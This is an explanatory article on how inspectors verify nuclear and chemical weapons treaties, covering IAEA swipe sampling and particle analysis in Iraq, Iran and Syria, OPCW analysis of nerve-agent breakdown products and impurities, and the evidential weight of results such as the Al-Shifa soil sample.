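Inspectors who can enter a building can collect the uranium and plutonium dust that settled there, rather than having to detect gas diluted over hundreds of kilometres. The dust particles are about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, and each keeps the isotopic make-up of the material it came from, apart from changes caused by slow radioactive decay.

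A nuclear site is full of legal uranium, so inspectors want to know whether any of it has a composition the state did not declare.

The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) explains why the agency chose to wipe surfaces. Soil, water and plant samples usually come from some distance away from a facility, where any traces are already heavily diluted, and a soil sample weighs about a kilogram. A cloth is small, the agency can choose one that contains very little uranium, and inspectors can take several samples from the same spot. The IAEA has used the method since 1996. Unlike wide-area sampling, it works only in places that inspectors already have a reason and a right to visit.

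### The path of one swipe

A swipe is a piece of cotton cloth 10 cm square. Staff at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, pack the cloths in a clean room. Each kit holds two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten swipes and resealable bags (Dixit, 2016, *Swipe check*). Inspectors open the kit only at the place they want to sample.

Inspectors work in pairs. They first swipe their own clothing so that the laboratory can recognise particles they brought from elsewhere, as Wagman describes in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*. One inspector then handles the used cloths while the other handles the clean equipment. They take duplicate swipes at each location, which lets separate laboratories analyse samples from the same surface and leaves spare material if a result needs checking.

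At Seibersdorf, staff replace the labels with a code that hides the country and the site. They screen each swipe for gamma rays and X-rays without opening the bag, which gives a rough estimate of how much uranium or other radioactive material the cloth holds. Analysts then assign at least two laboratories to examine the samples in detail.

*Bulk analysis* measures everything on the cloth at once. Chemists dissolve the swipe, add a known amount of a pure tracer isotope, extract the uranium and plutonium, and put them through a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. One such tracer is uranium-233, which is practically absent from nature. If they add a nanogram (a billionth of a gram) of it and then count 1,000 atoms of the swipe's own uranium for each tracer atom, the swipe held about a microgram (1,000 nanograms). Bulk analysis gives the total amount and average composition of the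 material, and takes three to four weeks on average.

*Particle analysis* examines the grains individually. The laboratory vacuums them off the cloth onto a small disc and fires a beam of ions at it, which knocks atoms out of each particle for a mass spectrometer to count. The Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* describes two passes at the European Commission's laboratory in Karlsruhe. The first finds the uranium particles among millions of dust grains and estimates their enrichment. The second measures all the uranium isotopes in individual particles. The two passes together can take less than 24 hours.

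### Why an average hides a particle

Enrichment is the share of uranium that is uranium-235. It is about 0.72 per cent in nature, 3 to 5 per cent in most power-reactor fuel and around 90 per cent in weapons. The bulk result E is the average of every particle's enrichment e, weighted by its mass m:

E = Σᵢ mᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Suppose a swipe from a plant that legally handles natural uranium holds one microgram of it. A particle one micrometre across contains about 4 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium, so the swipe holds the equivalent of 250,000 particles. Replacing one of them with a particle enriched to 90 per cent raises the average uranium-235 content from 0.72000 to 0.72036 per cent, a change of one part in 2,000. If the bulk measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of its value, the change is a tenth of that. It would take about 30 such particles to move the average by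 three standard deviations.

Particle analysis of that one grain clearly shows that it is enriched. The grain has nine atoms of uranium-235 for every atom of uranium-238, whereas a natural particle has 138 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Even an instrument that registered only one atom in a million could tell them apart, because it would count about 9,000 atoms of uranium-235 and 1,000 of uranium-238 from the enriched particle, against 72 and 9,900 from a natural one.

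A sample's average enrichment can also mislead when it differs from the natural level, because different mixtures can give the same bulk result. A microgram of uranium with an average enrichment of 0.80 per cent could be natural uranium mixed with about 220 particles of bomb-grade material, or with about 6,100 particles of ordinary reactor fuel at 4 per cent.

Particle analysis detects enriched uranium only if the laboratory measures an enriched particle. The IAEA Bulletin described automated runs covering a few square millimetres and up to several thousand uranium particles. If a swipe holds 250,000 particles and only one is enriched, a laboratory that measures 3,000 of them has a 1.2 per cent chance of including it. If 100 are enriched, the chance of measuring at least one is 1 − (1 − 100/250,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or 70 per cent. Having a second laboratory analyse a duplicate swipe in the same way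 raises the chance to 91 per cent.

Bulk analysis remains the better way to find faint traces of plutonium, because ordinary dust contains almost none that could mask them. In the IAEA Bulletin's example, bulk analysis of swipes from a plant that made highly enriched fuel clearly showed plutonium as well.

### What the ratios reveal

The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* lists what analysts can learn from a particle: how enriched the material is, whether it has been in a reactor, what process it went through and how old it is. Analysts use a different ratio to determine each of these.

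| Ratio | What it reveals | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 to uranium-238 | Enrichment | 1 to 138 in nature, 9 to 1 at 90 per cent |
| Uranium-236 to uranium-238 | Whether the uranium has been in a reactor | Practically zero in natural ore |
| Plutonium to uranium | Whether someone separated plutonium from used fuel | About 1 to 100 in used power-reactor fuel, far higher after separation |
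| Americium to plutonium | Time since the last purification | About 0.2 per cent after ten years, for weapons-grade plutonium |
| Cerium-144 to caesium-137 | Time since the fuel left the reactor | Falls to about 7 per cent of its starting value in three years |

The amount of americium in a plutonium particle shows how long ago the plutonium was last purified, because purification removes americium and plutonium-241 then decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Weapons-grade plutonium contains roughly 0.5 per cent plutonium-241, so after ten years a 4-picogram particle holds about 8 femtograms (thousandths of a picogram) of americium. The IAEA Bulletin gives the instrument's detection limit as the low femtograms, which is just sensitive enough to measure this amount. If a state says it stopped separating plutonium 20 years ago, a particle purified two years ago contradicts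 that claim.

Cerium-144 offers a similar check in hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers cut up used fuel. Its half-life is 285 days, so after ten years only about one atom in 7,000 is left. Inspectors who find it in a cell that has supposedly been idle for a decade have reason to question whether the cell was idle.

Dating uranium is much harder. It relies on measuring thorium-230, which builds up slowly because uranium-234, the isotope it forms from, has a half-life of about 245,000 years. After 20 years, a one-micrometre particle enriched to 90 per cent contains about 5,600 thorium-230 atoms, and a particle of natural uranium the same size contains about 30. Instruments detect only a fraction of these atoms. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that Seibersdorf and other laboratories were still developing the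 technique.

### Iraq after 1991

The agency adopted swipe sampling because of traces that an enrichment process had left at one of Iraq's nuclear sites. Bombing had destroyed the site, so inspectors could not carry out their usual checks and instead wiped the damaged equipment with cotton cloths. Dixit reports that the cloths held uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched.

In Iraq, the decisive particles were depleted uranium, the residue that enrichment always leaves, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Most plants stop at 0.2 to 0.3 per cent uranium-235 because going further costs too much. Iraq's residue was so depleted that, according to the IAEA Bulletin, only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. That method sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so they land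 in a different collector. Inspectors were not looking for it because nobody was known to be using it any more.

The extremely depleted particles had a very high likelihood ratio because they had hardly any innocent source, whereas uranium enriched to an unusual level might have come from a legal supplier abroad. Inspectors could also infer from the particles what kind of equipment to look for. After further inspections and analyses, Iraq disclosed its enrichment programme. Other samples revealed undeclared irradiation of uranium to make very small amounts of plutonium, and uranium from three ore bodies, one of which yielded it as a by-product at a phosphate plant. Sampling continued until 1998 to check Iraq's final declarations.

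### Ruling out contamination

A method that can detect a single particle can also detect contamination, such as a particle that fell off an inspector's sleeve. The agency therefore mixes control samples with the inspection samples it sends to laboratories, under the same codes. It uses *blanks*, which are clean cloths, to measure the false alarm rate, and cloths spiked with a known amount of material to measure the detection probability.

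A laboratory must analyse many blank samples to show that its false alarm rate is low. One that has analysed 100 without a false positive could still have a true rate of 3 per cent, which would mean 18 false alarms among 600 samples. If two laboratories have that rate and their errors are independent, both will report a false positive on only about one sample in 1,100. The errors are not independent if the particle was already on the inspector's glove, since both duplicates would then carry it. The swipe of the inspector's own clothing is a check for such contamination.

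*Uranium reference particles* are microscopic grains of known isotopic composition, made in a laboratory to help correct measurement errors. A technician measures them on the same instrument as the unknown particles and corrects for any difference from the known values. One common error occurs when a hydrogen atom sticks to an atom of uranium-235. The pair weighs almost the same as uranium-236, so a natural particle can seem to have been in a reactor. Measuring a reference particle that contains no uranium-236 shows how large the false signal is.

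Tests of a laser instrument at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States show why such checks matter. The instrument vaporises one spot of dust at a time and makes 120,000 enrichment measurements in ten minutes, which might one day let inspectors screen samples on site. According to NS Energy, researchers mixed gadolinium particles, a safer stand-in for uranium, from certified reference materials. The instrument picked out a few highly enriched particles among a large excess of others, but its readings were about 25 per cent too low, an error nobody would have noticed without a known mixture.

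The last safeguard is the IAEA's Network of Analytical Laboratories. The agency regularly has the laboratories measure the same materials and compares their results. In mid-2025 the network had 26 laboratories, run by 13 states and the European Commission, though not all of them handle swipes. Spreading the work among them also makes it harder for an accused state to blame one laboratory or government for an unwelcome result.

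### Iran and the imported centrifuge parts

None of these checks helps with a particle that really was in the building but came from another country. IAEA inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles at Iran's enrichment site at Natanz and then at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Iran had declared no enrichment to such levels, and in 2003 it said the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad.

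If all the contamination had come in on imported parts, as Iran claimed, parts made in Iran should have picked up much the same mixture. But the agency told its Board of Governors in 2004 that the Iranian parts carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while the imported ones carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to about 36 per cent was also much more common at the workshop than at Natanz. Iran's explanation did not account for these results, though they did not prove that Iran had made the material.

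To go further, the IAEA needed a reference sample from the supplier. Iran's centrifuge parts had come through the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold his country's centrifuge technology. In 2005 Pakistan gave the agency centrifuge components to swipe, and the agency compared the particles on them with those from Iran. That September it reported that the results tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles, but that it could not reach a firm conclusion about all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched uranium.

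Iran had at first denied using nuclear material in centrifuge tests, but in October 2003 it admitted that it had run centrifuges with uranium gas at the Kalaye workshop. Imported parts probably explained most of the highly enriched particles, but Iran had still hidden enrichment work. Testing the explanation about imported parts took two years and depended on another government's willingness to hand over parts.

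### How many samples, and how analysts read them

The IAEA now collects about 600 environmental samples a year, twice as many as a decade earlier, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). It collected just over 470 in 2021. By then the total was about 15,000, from more than 450 locations in 84 countries. That averages around 600 a year since 1996, which is higher than the yearly counts above would imply, perhaps because the total includes duplicate samples.

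Laboratory capacity has not kept up. Seibersdorf can handle at most a fifth of the samples, and qualifying a new laboratory takes two to five years. Balsley and colleagues found that the average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components before the laboratories finished analyzing the samples, so swipes are mostly useful for detecting past activity rather than for warning that a bomb is being built.

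The results then go to evaluators in Vienna, who compare them with what the state declared. Schoeppner, Dabbs and colleagues (2023), all IAEA staff, note in *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards* that the growing quantity and variety of data make this harder. They use model data to show how evaluators can combine several types of measurement to confirm that a site has no undeclared activity.

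Confirming that undeclared material is absent is harder than detecting it. If a laboratory measures 3,000 particles from a swipe and all of them fit the declaration, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 particles on the swipe do not fit. A swipe with 250,000 particles could still hold nearly 250 that do not fit and were never measured.

The spread of enrichment across a sample helps evaluators interpret an unusual particle. *The Benefits of LG-SIMS Automated Particle Measurement (APM) Screening Data* explains that the IAEA may base a finding only on the precise second-pass measurements, but that evaluators can use the rough first pass to see this spread. One particle at 90 per cent enrichment among thousands at 4 per cent could be a stray. A continuous range from depleted to highly enriched uranium, like the one in Iraq, suggests that someone was enriching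 uranium nearby.

### Syria and Iran in 2025 and 2026

Syria is the most recent case in which particles provided useful evidence. Israel bombed a building in Deir al-Zor province in 2007, and the IAEA spent years investigating whether it had been a reactor. In 2024, inspectors took samples at three other locations thought to be connected with it. According to IAEA head Rafael Grossi, quoted in Shetty (2025), one location had many particles of processed natural uranium, some of them consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide. The composition pointed to an early stage of making reactor fuel, but could not show how much fuel there had been.

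The particles from 2024 led the agency to put a specific question to Syria. The new government, which had replaced Bashar al-Assad's, said it had no information to explain them, but it let inspectors in. By September 2026 the agency had confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor under construction. It had also verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected location, 55 tonnes of it already made into fuel rods, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*.

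In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran: Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. Grossi told the IAEA's board in June 2025 that the agency had been seeking explanations ever since. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for Varamin, Turquzabad or another site, Lavisan-Shian. It judged that these three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. This time the agency had no equivalent of the Pakistani parts to help it test an innocent explanation.

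Inspectors have not returned to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. According to a statement that the UK government (2026) published in June, Iran was blocking field checks everywhere except the Bushehr power plant. As a result, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to check, including some 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Sampling may still be possible despite the bomb damage, since inspectors first took swipe samples in a bombed plant in Iraq. If inspectors return, swipes could help show whether anyone enriched uranium beyond 60 per cent at the Iranian sites, but not how much of the 440 kg is left or where it went.

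## Chemical weapons: breakdown products and reference samples

Uranium dust can persist for years, but nerve agents usually break down sooner. Sarin kills by reacting with an enzyme that the nerves depend on, but it also reacts with water, so rain and damp soil destroy it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, may arrive weeks or months after an alleged attack. By then they are mostly looking for the agent's breakdown products.

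### What remains of a nerve agent

Water breaks sarin down in two steps. It first replaces the fluorine atom, leaving isopropyl methylphosphonic acid (IMPA). Much more slowly, it then removes the isopropyl group, leaving methylphosphonic acid (MPA). The bond between phosphorus and carbon survives both steps, and few natural substances contain such a bond.

If damp soil starts with 1,000 parts per billion of sarin and half of it breaks down every two days, a laboratory with a detection limit of one part per billion could no longer find the sarin after 20 days. After 30 days, only 0.03 parts per billion of sarin would remain, along with about 985 of its breakdown product, IMPA, if none had washed away. The real rate varies widely with temperature and acidity, but soil sampled a month after contamination will usually contain far more IMPA than sarin.

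Isopropyl methylphosphonic acid (IMPA) is strong evidence of sarin because it keeps the isopropyl group that distinguishes sarin from other nerve agents. Methylphosphonic acid (MPA) is weaker evidence because soman, VX and some flame retardants also break down into it. IMPA slowly breaks down into MPA, so the older a sample is, the harder it is to tell which agent was used.

Breakdown products are also poor evidence of when an attack took place or how much agent it involved. The agent reacts with water faster in warm weather, whereas americium builds up in a plutonium particle at a fixed rate. An unknown share of the agent evaporates before it can react, and rain carries off some of the rest.

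On the recommendation of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, its Director-General set up a working group of 17 experts to study what else investigators can learn from a sample. According to the group's report, *Chemical Forensics* (2026), investigators may also analyze materials that retain traces, such as plants from the scene or samples from exposed people.

### Separating and recognising compounds

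A soil extract can contain hundreds of compounds, so chemists separate them before they try to identify any. In a gas chromatograph, a stream of gas carries the vaporised sample through a long, narrow tube. Compounds that cling more strongly to the coating inside the tube come out later. The exact time depends on the tube and the temperature, so laboratories convert it into a retention index by running a series of simple hydrocarbons on the same instrument:

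I = 100 × [n + (t − tₙ) / (tₙ₊₁ − tₙ)]

Here t is the time the unknown compound takes to come out, and tₙ and tₙ₊₁ are the times for the hydrocarbons with n and n + 1 carbon atoms that come out just before and just after it. If the 16-carbon hydrocarbon takes 20.0 minutes, the 17-carbon one 21.0 minutes and the unknown 20.7 minutes, the index is 1,670. Another laboratory that uses the same coating should get nearly the same number.

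Each compound then enters a mass spectrometer, where a beam of electrons breaks its molecules into charged fragments. The instrument sorts the fragments by mass, and software compares the resulting pattern, called a spectrum, with a library of reference spectra.

Chemists check both the spectrum and the retention index because closely related compounds often break into the same fragments. Two compounds that differ only in the arrangement of a side chain may have almost identical spectra but come out of the tube at different times. The OPCW working group suggests treating an impurity as identified if its spectrum scores at least 80 against the reference and its retention index is within 20 units of the reference value.

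The index alone would be a weak test. The OPCW panel that vets reference data lists values proposed for approval in its *Report of the Fifty-Ninth Meeting of the Validation Group* (2025), and they run from about 1,100 to 2,700. If unrelated compounds were spread evenly over that range, about one in 40 would fall inside the window by chance. The index is still useful because it excludes most compounds that happen to have a similar spectrum.

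The acids that nerve agents leave behind do not vaporise well, so chemists either convert them into more volatile compounds for gas chromatography or use liquid chromatography instead. The OPCW laboratory's criteria for an official finding call for two independent methods that each give detailed information about the molecule. Laboratories typically support the result by comparing it with a reference sample of the compound.

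### Field instruments and designated laboratories

Inspectors can do some of this work on site. They carry a reduced version of the OPCW's reference database, which combines spectra and retention indices, and can use a selection program to load only part of it for a given inspection. They may use data on chemicals outside the treaty's control lists only if the inspected state agrees (OPCW, 2026). Some breakdown products and starting materials are not on those lists, so a state that does not agree can limit which chemicals the field instrument recognises.

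Off-site analysis takes longer but allows more methods. Two laboratories from an approved network analyse the samples. The convention entitles the inspected state to keep a portion of every sample, so its own chemists can test the same material if it disputes a result. A result from a single laboratory is easier to dispute. In 1998 the United States bombed the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan partly because of one laboratory's analysis of a soil sample, and that analysis was later disputed.

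As with nuclear swipes, laboratories run blanks to catch contamination and spiked controls to measure losses. If a laboratory adds 100 parts per billion of a compound to a control and measures 30, the procedure is losing 70 per cent. A real sample would then need more than three times as much of the compound to give the same signal as it would if nothing were lost. A negative result means little until the laboratory has shown that it can find the compound in that kind of soil. Inspectors also need background samples from nearby, because other substances in the ground can affect the measurement and the apparent level of impurities.

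To join the network, a laboratory must be accredited and have taken at least three of the OPCW's last five proficiency tests, in which it has to identify chemicals in prepared samples. It must also have scored three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent tests. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) listed 29 laboratories in 24 states that March. Four of them were temporarily suspended, meaning they keep their designation but receive no real samples. Four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had fallen short of the required grades in their latest three tests.

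Three good results are weak evidence that a laboratory is reliable. A laboratory that would fail one test in ten has a 73 per cent chance of passing three in a row and a 35 per cent chance of passing ten, so a long record is much better evidence. Laboratories normally have to take a test every year, which gradually exposes the less reliable ones.

Like the IAEA's network, this one has laboratories in rival states, including China, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

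### What the reference database holds

All of these identifications depend on reference data for the compound. The OPCW Central Analytical Database, which reached version 28 in January 2026, holds more than 14,700 entries on 10,720 chemicals, according to the OPCW working group. The entries cover six analytical techniques and include chemicals on the control lists, the derivatives that chemists make from them for analysis, and related starting materials and breakdown products.

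Coverage is uneven. Chemicals have fewer than 1.4 entries each on average, so on these counts most have only one. Just 315 entries are for tandem mass spectrometry, which breaks a molecule's fragments into smaller pieces, and 35 are for gas chromatography with high-resolution mass spectrometry, one of the most useful techniques for faint impurities.

New entries go through two checks. The Validation Group, a panel of analytical chemists, first grades the data that laboratories submit. An A means the data are accepted, and a B means they are accepted after minor corrections. If the group accepts a spectrum but rejects the matching retention index, it holds the spectrum back and asks the laboratory to resubmit both. If it rejects the spectrum, it rejects the index too. For an unfamiliar class of compounds, it may ask for retention data from another instrument. The OPCW's Executive Council,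 a body of government representatives, must then approve the data.

This process guards against bad data, but it takes time. States added new groups of nerve agents to the control lists in November 2019, and the database version released in January 2026 was still adding data on them. In April 2025 the OPCW validators began to review about 350 already evaluated data sets on unlisted chemicals that they had not yet sent to the council. They also agreed to identify the data the database most needed, which nobody had done comprehensively since 2015.

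If a compound is missing from the database, the software cannot match it correctly, although it may return a close relative. Chemists then have to work out the structure from other evidence. High-resolution mass spectrometry can show which atoms the molecule contains, and nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures how atoms respond in a strong magnetic field, can show how they are connected. To confirm the structure, a laboratory can obtain or make a reference sample of the proposed compound and run it on the same instruments. An inspector with a field instrument usually cannot do this, so an unmatched signal on site is a reason to send the sample to a designated laboratory, which can.

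Predicted data may fill some of the gaps. In 2025 the OPCW funded a project at the University of Alberta that used machine learning to predict spectra and retention indices for compounds that nobody had yet measured. The working group recommends that laboratories test whether such data are reliable and that any database label them as predictions. A chemist can use a predicted spectrum to decide which compound to suspect, but still needs a reference sample to confirm it.

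### When the laboratory finds nothing

A negative result can mean that nobody used an agent, that the traces have gone, or that the laboratory could not recognise them. These explanations become harder to tell apart as time passes. Suppose that after a real attack, samples taken within a week would show traces 90 per cent of the time, but samples taken a year later only 20 per cent of the time. An investigator who starts with a 50 per cent probability that an attack took place should lower it to 9 per cent after a negative result in the first week, but only to 44 per cent after a negative result a year later.

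These figures are invented, but the effect is real and benefits a state that delays access. The OPCW working group therefore wants investigators to reach a site as soon as practical. It also wants sampling procedures to account for later forensic work from the start, because police and medical teams usually arrive before inspectors and may disturb the scene.

### What impurities reveal

Chemical forensics starts once a laboratory has identified the agent. No chemical is completely pure, so analysts use the other substances in the sample to work out whether it shares an origin with another sample, or which starting material or production method was used. In a crude sample of sulfur mustard that the working group uses as an example, dozens of faint signals appear alongside the agent's, each less than 1 per cent of the main one. They come from unreacted ingredients, by-products, stabilisers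 and breakdown products, and only some of them help to distinguish one batch from another.

| Trace | What it can link | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Impurities | Samples to each other, a product to its starting material or production method | Many react and disappear |
| Isotope ratios | A product, or its breakdown products, to a starting material | Differences are small, and the most detailed method needs a lot of fairly pure material |
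| Trace metals and plasticisers | An agent to a container | They reveal storage rather than production |

Isotope ratios help because the atoms in a starting material mostly pass unchanged into the product. For example, the proportion of deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, varies between sources. Phosphorus and fluorine, two of the main elements in sarin, are no use here because each has only one stable isotope.

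The usual instrument measures the average isotope ratio across the whole molecule. Two samples can have the same average even if their deuterium is distributed differently within the molecule, just as different mixtures of uranium particles can have the same bulk enrichment. Nuclear magnetic resonance can measure each position separately, and researchers have used it to match sarin and soman to their starting materials. The method may also work on breakdown products, which would help with samples too old for an impurity comparison.

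### The sarin from Ltamenah

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, created in 2018 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, applied these methods to attacks on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017 and published its first report in 2020. Laboratories had already confirmed sarin-related compounds in the samples, so the remaining question was where the sarin came from.

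For comparison, the team had samples from Khan Shaykhun, another Syrian town, where an attack on 4 April 2017 had also involved sarin, and a sarin precursor from Syria's own stockpile. Syria had joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors had kept samples of the precursor when the OPCW and the United Nations removed the stockpile in 2014. Like the centrifuge parts from Pakistan, the precursor samples were available only because a government had given inspectors access.

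An earlier joint OPCW and UN investigation had found three specific impurities in both the Khan Shaykhun sarin and the stockpile precursor. The team found a similar set in samples from the Ltamenah attacks. A designated laboratory then made sarin from different samples of the precursor, including two portions from Syria's stockpile, and compared the by-products with those from the field. According to the OPCW working group, the two sets of by-products correlated strongly. The experiment was a better test than comparing impurities alone because it showed that the stockpile material could produce the observed pattern.

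The investigators also examined the inside of three metal fragments consistent with parts of a chemical bomb to test whether somebody had staged the evidence. They concluded that nobody had added sarin or its ingredients to the remains of conventional weapons.

The working group does not estimate how often sarin from an unrelated source would show the same impurities, so nobody can quantify the strength of the match. A link to a stockpile also does not show who held the material at the time of the attack, just as matching petrol from an arson to a filling station's tank does not show which customer bought it. To identify who held the sarin, the team used flight data, munition fragments, intercepted communications and witness accounts.

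In another Syrian case, the team considered whether the sulfur mustard used in the town of Marea in September 2015 had come from government stocks seized by an armed group. It judged this extremely unlikely because the Marea samples contained impurities from one production method and the government's mustard contained impurities from another. A mismatch is not always so informative, because ageing can make two portions of the same batch look different, but the Marea comparison relied on impurities specific to each production method.

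### Too few samples

Drug laboratories can compare a new seizure with hundreds or thousands of earlier ones. A set of reference samples for a chemical weapon may contain only tens, because attacks are rare and governments keep their data secret. Statistical methods can easily find false patterns in so few samples.

Suppose a laboratory measures 500 impurities in five batches made by one method and five made by another. Even if no impurity depended on the method, each would have about a 0.8 per cent chance of being higher in all five batches of one group than in any batch of the other. The laboratory should therefore expect about four of the 500 to separate the two groups perfectly by chance. With ten batches of each kind, the expected number falls to about 0.005.

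Researchers therefore test a classification method on samples that were not used to build it. Several doctoral studies that the OPCW working group reviewed did this or something close to it. Karin Höjer Holmgren in Sweden built models that could distinguish six ways of making one nerve agent and 11 ways of making sulfur mustard, and checked two of the methods on separate test samples. Carla Orlandi in France used a pesticide in place of a nerve agent. Her models correctly classified batches made independently a year later, as well as traces added to water and soil. She did not let those traces age, so the test did not cover the main difficulty of a real investigation.

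Solja Säde in Finland compared statistical methods on the same data. Six methods of classifying samples gave similar results, but three methods of selecting the most important impurities disagreed considerably. An investigator could therefore have good reason to trust a classification but struggle to explain to a court which impurities justified it.

A larger trial, Icarus, began in 2024 and was due to finish in 2026. Fourteen laboratories received 19 unlabelled samples. Nine were of a stand-in for a nerve agent, and the other ten were of its two starting materials. The laboratories had to match the nine stand-in samples to one another by source. The organisers kept the people who designed the exercise apart from those who analysed the samples. They also planned to compare each laboratory's conclusions with those of all 14 working together, to see whether pooled data give better answers.

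Without more reference samples, an expert can say that two profiles are consistent with a common origin but not how strongly the evidence supports one. Calculating a likelihood ratio, which measures that strength, requires many pairs of samples known to be related and many known to be unrelated. The working group found that chemical weapons investigators have no established way to calculate one.

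### Sharing the data

Eight of the working group's 19 recommendations concern data. The group's main proposal is a database with two linked parts, one for spectra and one for the impurities that each production method leaves. The existing database would not be enough because it is meant to identify chemicals, not trace where they came from. The group suggests at least three reference samples for each source or method, made on different days and by different chemists. It would call an impurity "presumptive" if one laboratory had linked it to a method and "confirmed" if two or more had. It also recommends that the OPCW recruit a data scientist to help build and maintain the new database.

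Governments have reasons to withhold data, since details of how an impurity forms could help somebody make the agent, and raw measurements could reveal which laboratory, and therefore which state, had produced a sample. The group proposes leaving out raw data at first, sharing only the minimum needed for forensic work and making the OPCW the custodian. Several laboratories in different countries could also use the same method, so that no result would point to one of them.

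The group also recommends common rules for reporting how confident a laboratory is in its findings, closer contact between investigators and chemists, forensic training for first responders, and more work with specialist laboratories outside the network. It proposes adding forensic questions to the proficiency tests. An earlier attempt to include an optional extra sample failed because few laboratories took part, so the group suggests a realistic scenario, more time and some form of recognition for laboratories that succeed. The recommendations are addressed to the OPCW, and governments can still withhold their data.

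Even a well-stocked database would not let inspectors find a hidden factory. The group found no known method that can link an agent to a particular production site without reference samples. Investigators can show that two attacks used the same batch, or that an agent came from a stockpile they have sampled, but they usually have no samples from an undeclared plant.

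## From a positive sample to a finding of violation

A laboratory can identify a substance correctly without showing that a state broke a treaty. The highly enriched uranium particles found in Iran were real, but most had probably arrived on Pakistani parts. How strongly a positive result points to a violation depends on how often innocent sites produce the same result and how likely a violation was before anyone took the sample.

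### What one match is worth

The likelihood ratio tells an investigator how far to change an earlier opinion:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 in 100 chemical plants of some type secretly makes a nerve-agent ingredient, so the odds that any one plant is violating are 1 to 99. A soil test at one plant is positive, and a positive result is 100 times as likely at a violating plant as at an innocent one. The odds that this plant is violating become 100 to 99, a probability of just over 50 per cent.

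Suppose that 100 of 10,000 plants violate the ban, and that the test is positive at 90 per cent of those and 0.9 per cent of the others. It would then flag 90 violators and about 89 compliant plants, so only about half of the plants that test positive would be violators.

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first. If intercepted orders for equipment are also 100 times more likely at a violating plant than at a compliant one, the odds of a violation rise to 10,000 to 99, a probability of about 99 per cent.

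Sending the other half of the same soil to a second laboratory usually adds much less. Suppose that, of the 0.9 per cent false-alarm rate, 0.8 comes from soil that really contains the chemical for an innocent reason, such as a neighbour's spill or a dirty spade, and only 0.1 comes from laboratory mistakes. Both laboratories will find the chemical in contaminated soil, so 0.8 per cent of innocent plants will still test positive at both. The ratio for two positive results is then 90 to 0.8, or about 112, barely more than for one.

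| Probability before any test | After one positive test | After a second test on the same soil | After independent evidence of equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 53% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 93% | 99.9% |

A second laboratory is still worth paying for because it catches the first one's mistakes, but the investigator needs soil from another spot, or a different kind of trace, to rule out contaminated soil.

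### The soil from Al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, US cruise missiles struck al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA had reported that soil from near the plant contained EMPTA, an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Other intelligence linked the plant to Osama bin Laden's money.

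Two former members of the National Security Council staff set out the government's case in The New York Review of Books. EMPTA forms near the end of VX production, and the CIA had concluded that only VX production could explain the quantity in the soil, ruling out even an accident. Officials also cited links between the plant and Iraqi weapons scientists. In 2001 a former al-Qaeda member, Jamal al-Fadl, testified that the group had helped Sudan's government try to make chemical weapons in Khartoum. He placed the work in Hilat Koko, a few miles from Al-Shifa, so his testimony is better evidence of a programme in the city than of one at the plant. The two former officials accepted that the missiles might have hit the wrong site, but thought it most plausible that both sites were involved.

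Critics attacked the CIA's handling of the sample because one operative had collected the soil and nobody could prove that it had remained untouched. The former officials replied that a spy collecting soil cannot meet a court's standards of evidence, and that revealing more would have endangered him. This fairly explains why the evidence was weak but does not make it stronger. Only one laboratory analysed the soil, and the US government refused to let an independent one test it, according to Human Rights Watch. The government also did not publish results from blanks or from soil elsewhere in Khartoum, so outsiders could not tell whether the equipment was clean or whether EMPTA was also present in soil unconnected with the plant.

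Critics also disputed the chemistry, and some suggested that the EMPTA came from an insecticide. According to Hansard (1998), the British government told Parliament that neither the Americans nor Porton Down, its own chemical defence laboratory, knew of any commercial use for EMPTA. An OPCW spokesperson quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Empta* said that it did have legitimate uses. Confusion with the insecticide fonofos is the easiest objection to answer. The corresponding breakdown product of fonofos is 14 mass units heavier than EMPTA (it has one more carbon and two more hydrogen atoms), and a competent laboratory with a mass spectrometer would see the difference. But nobody outside the government could check this without the spectrum.

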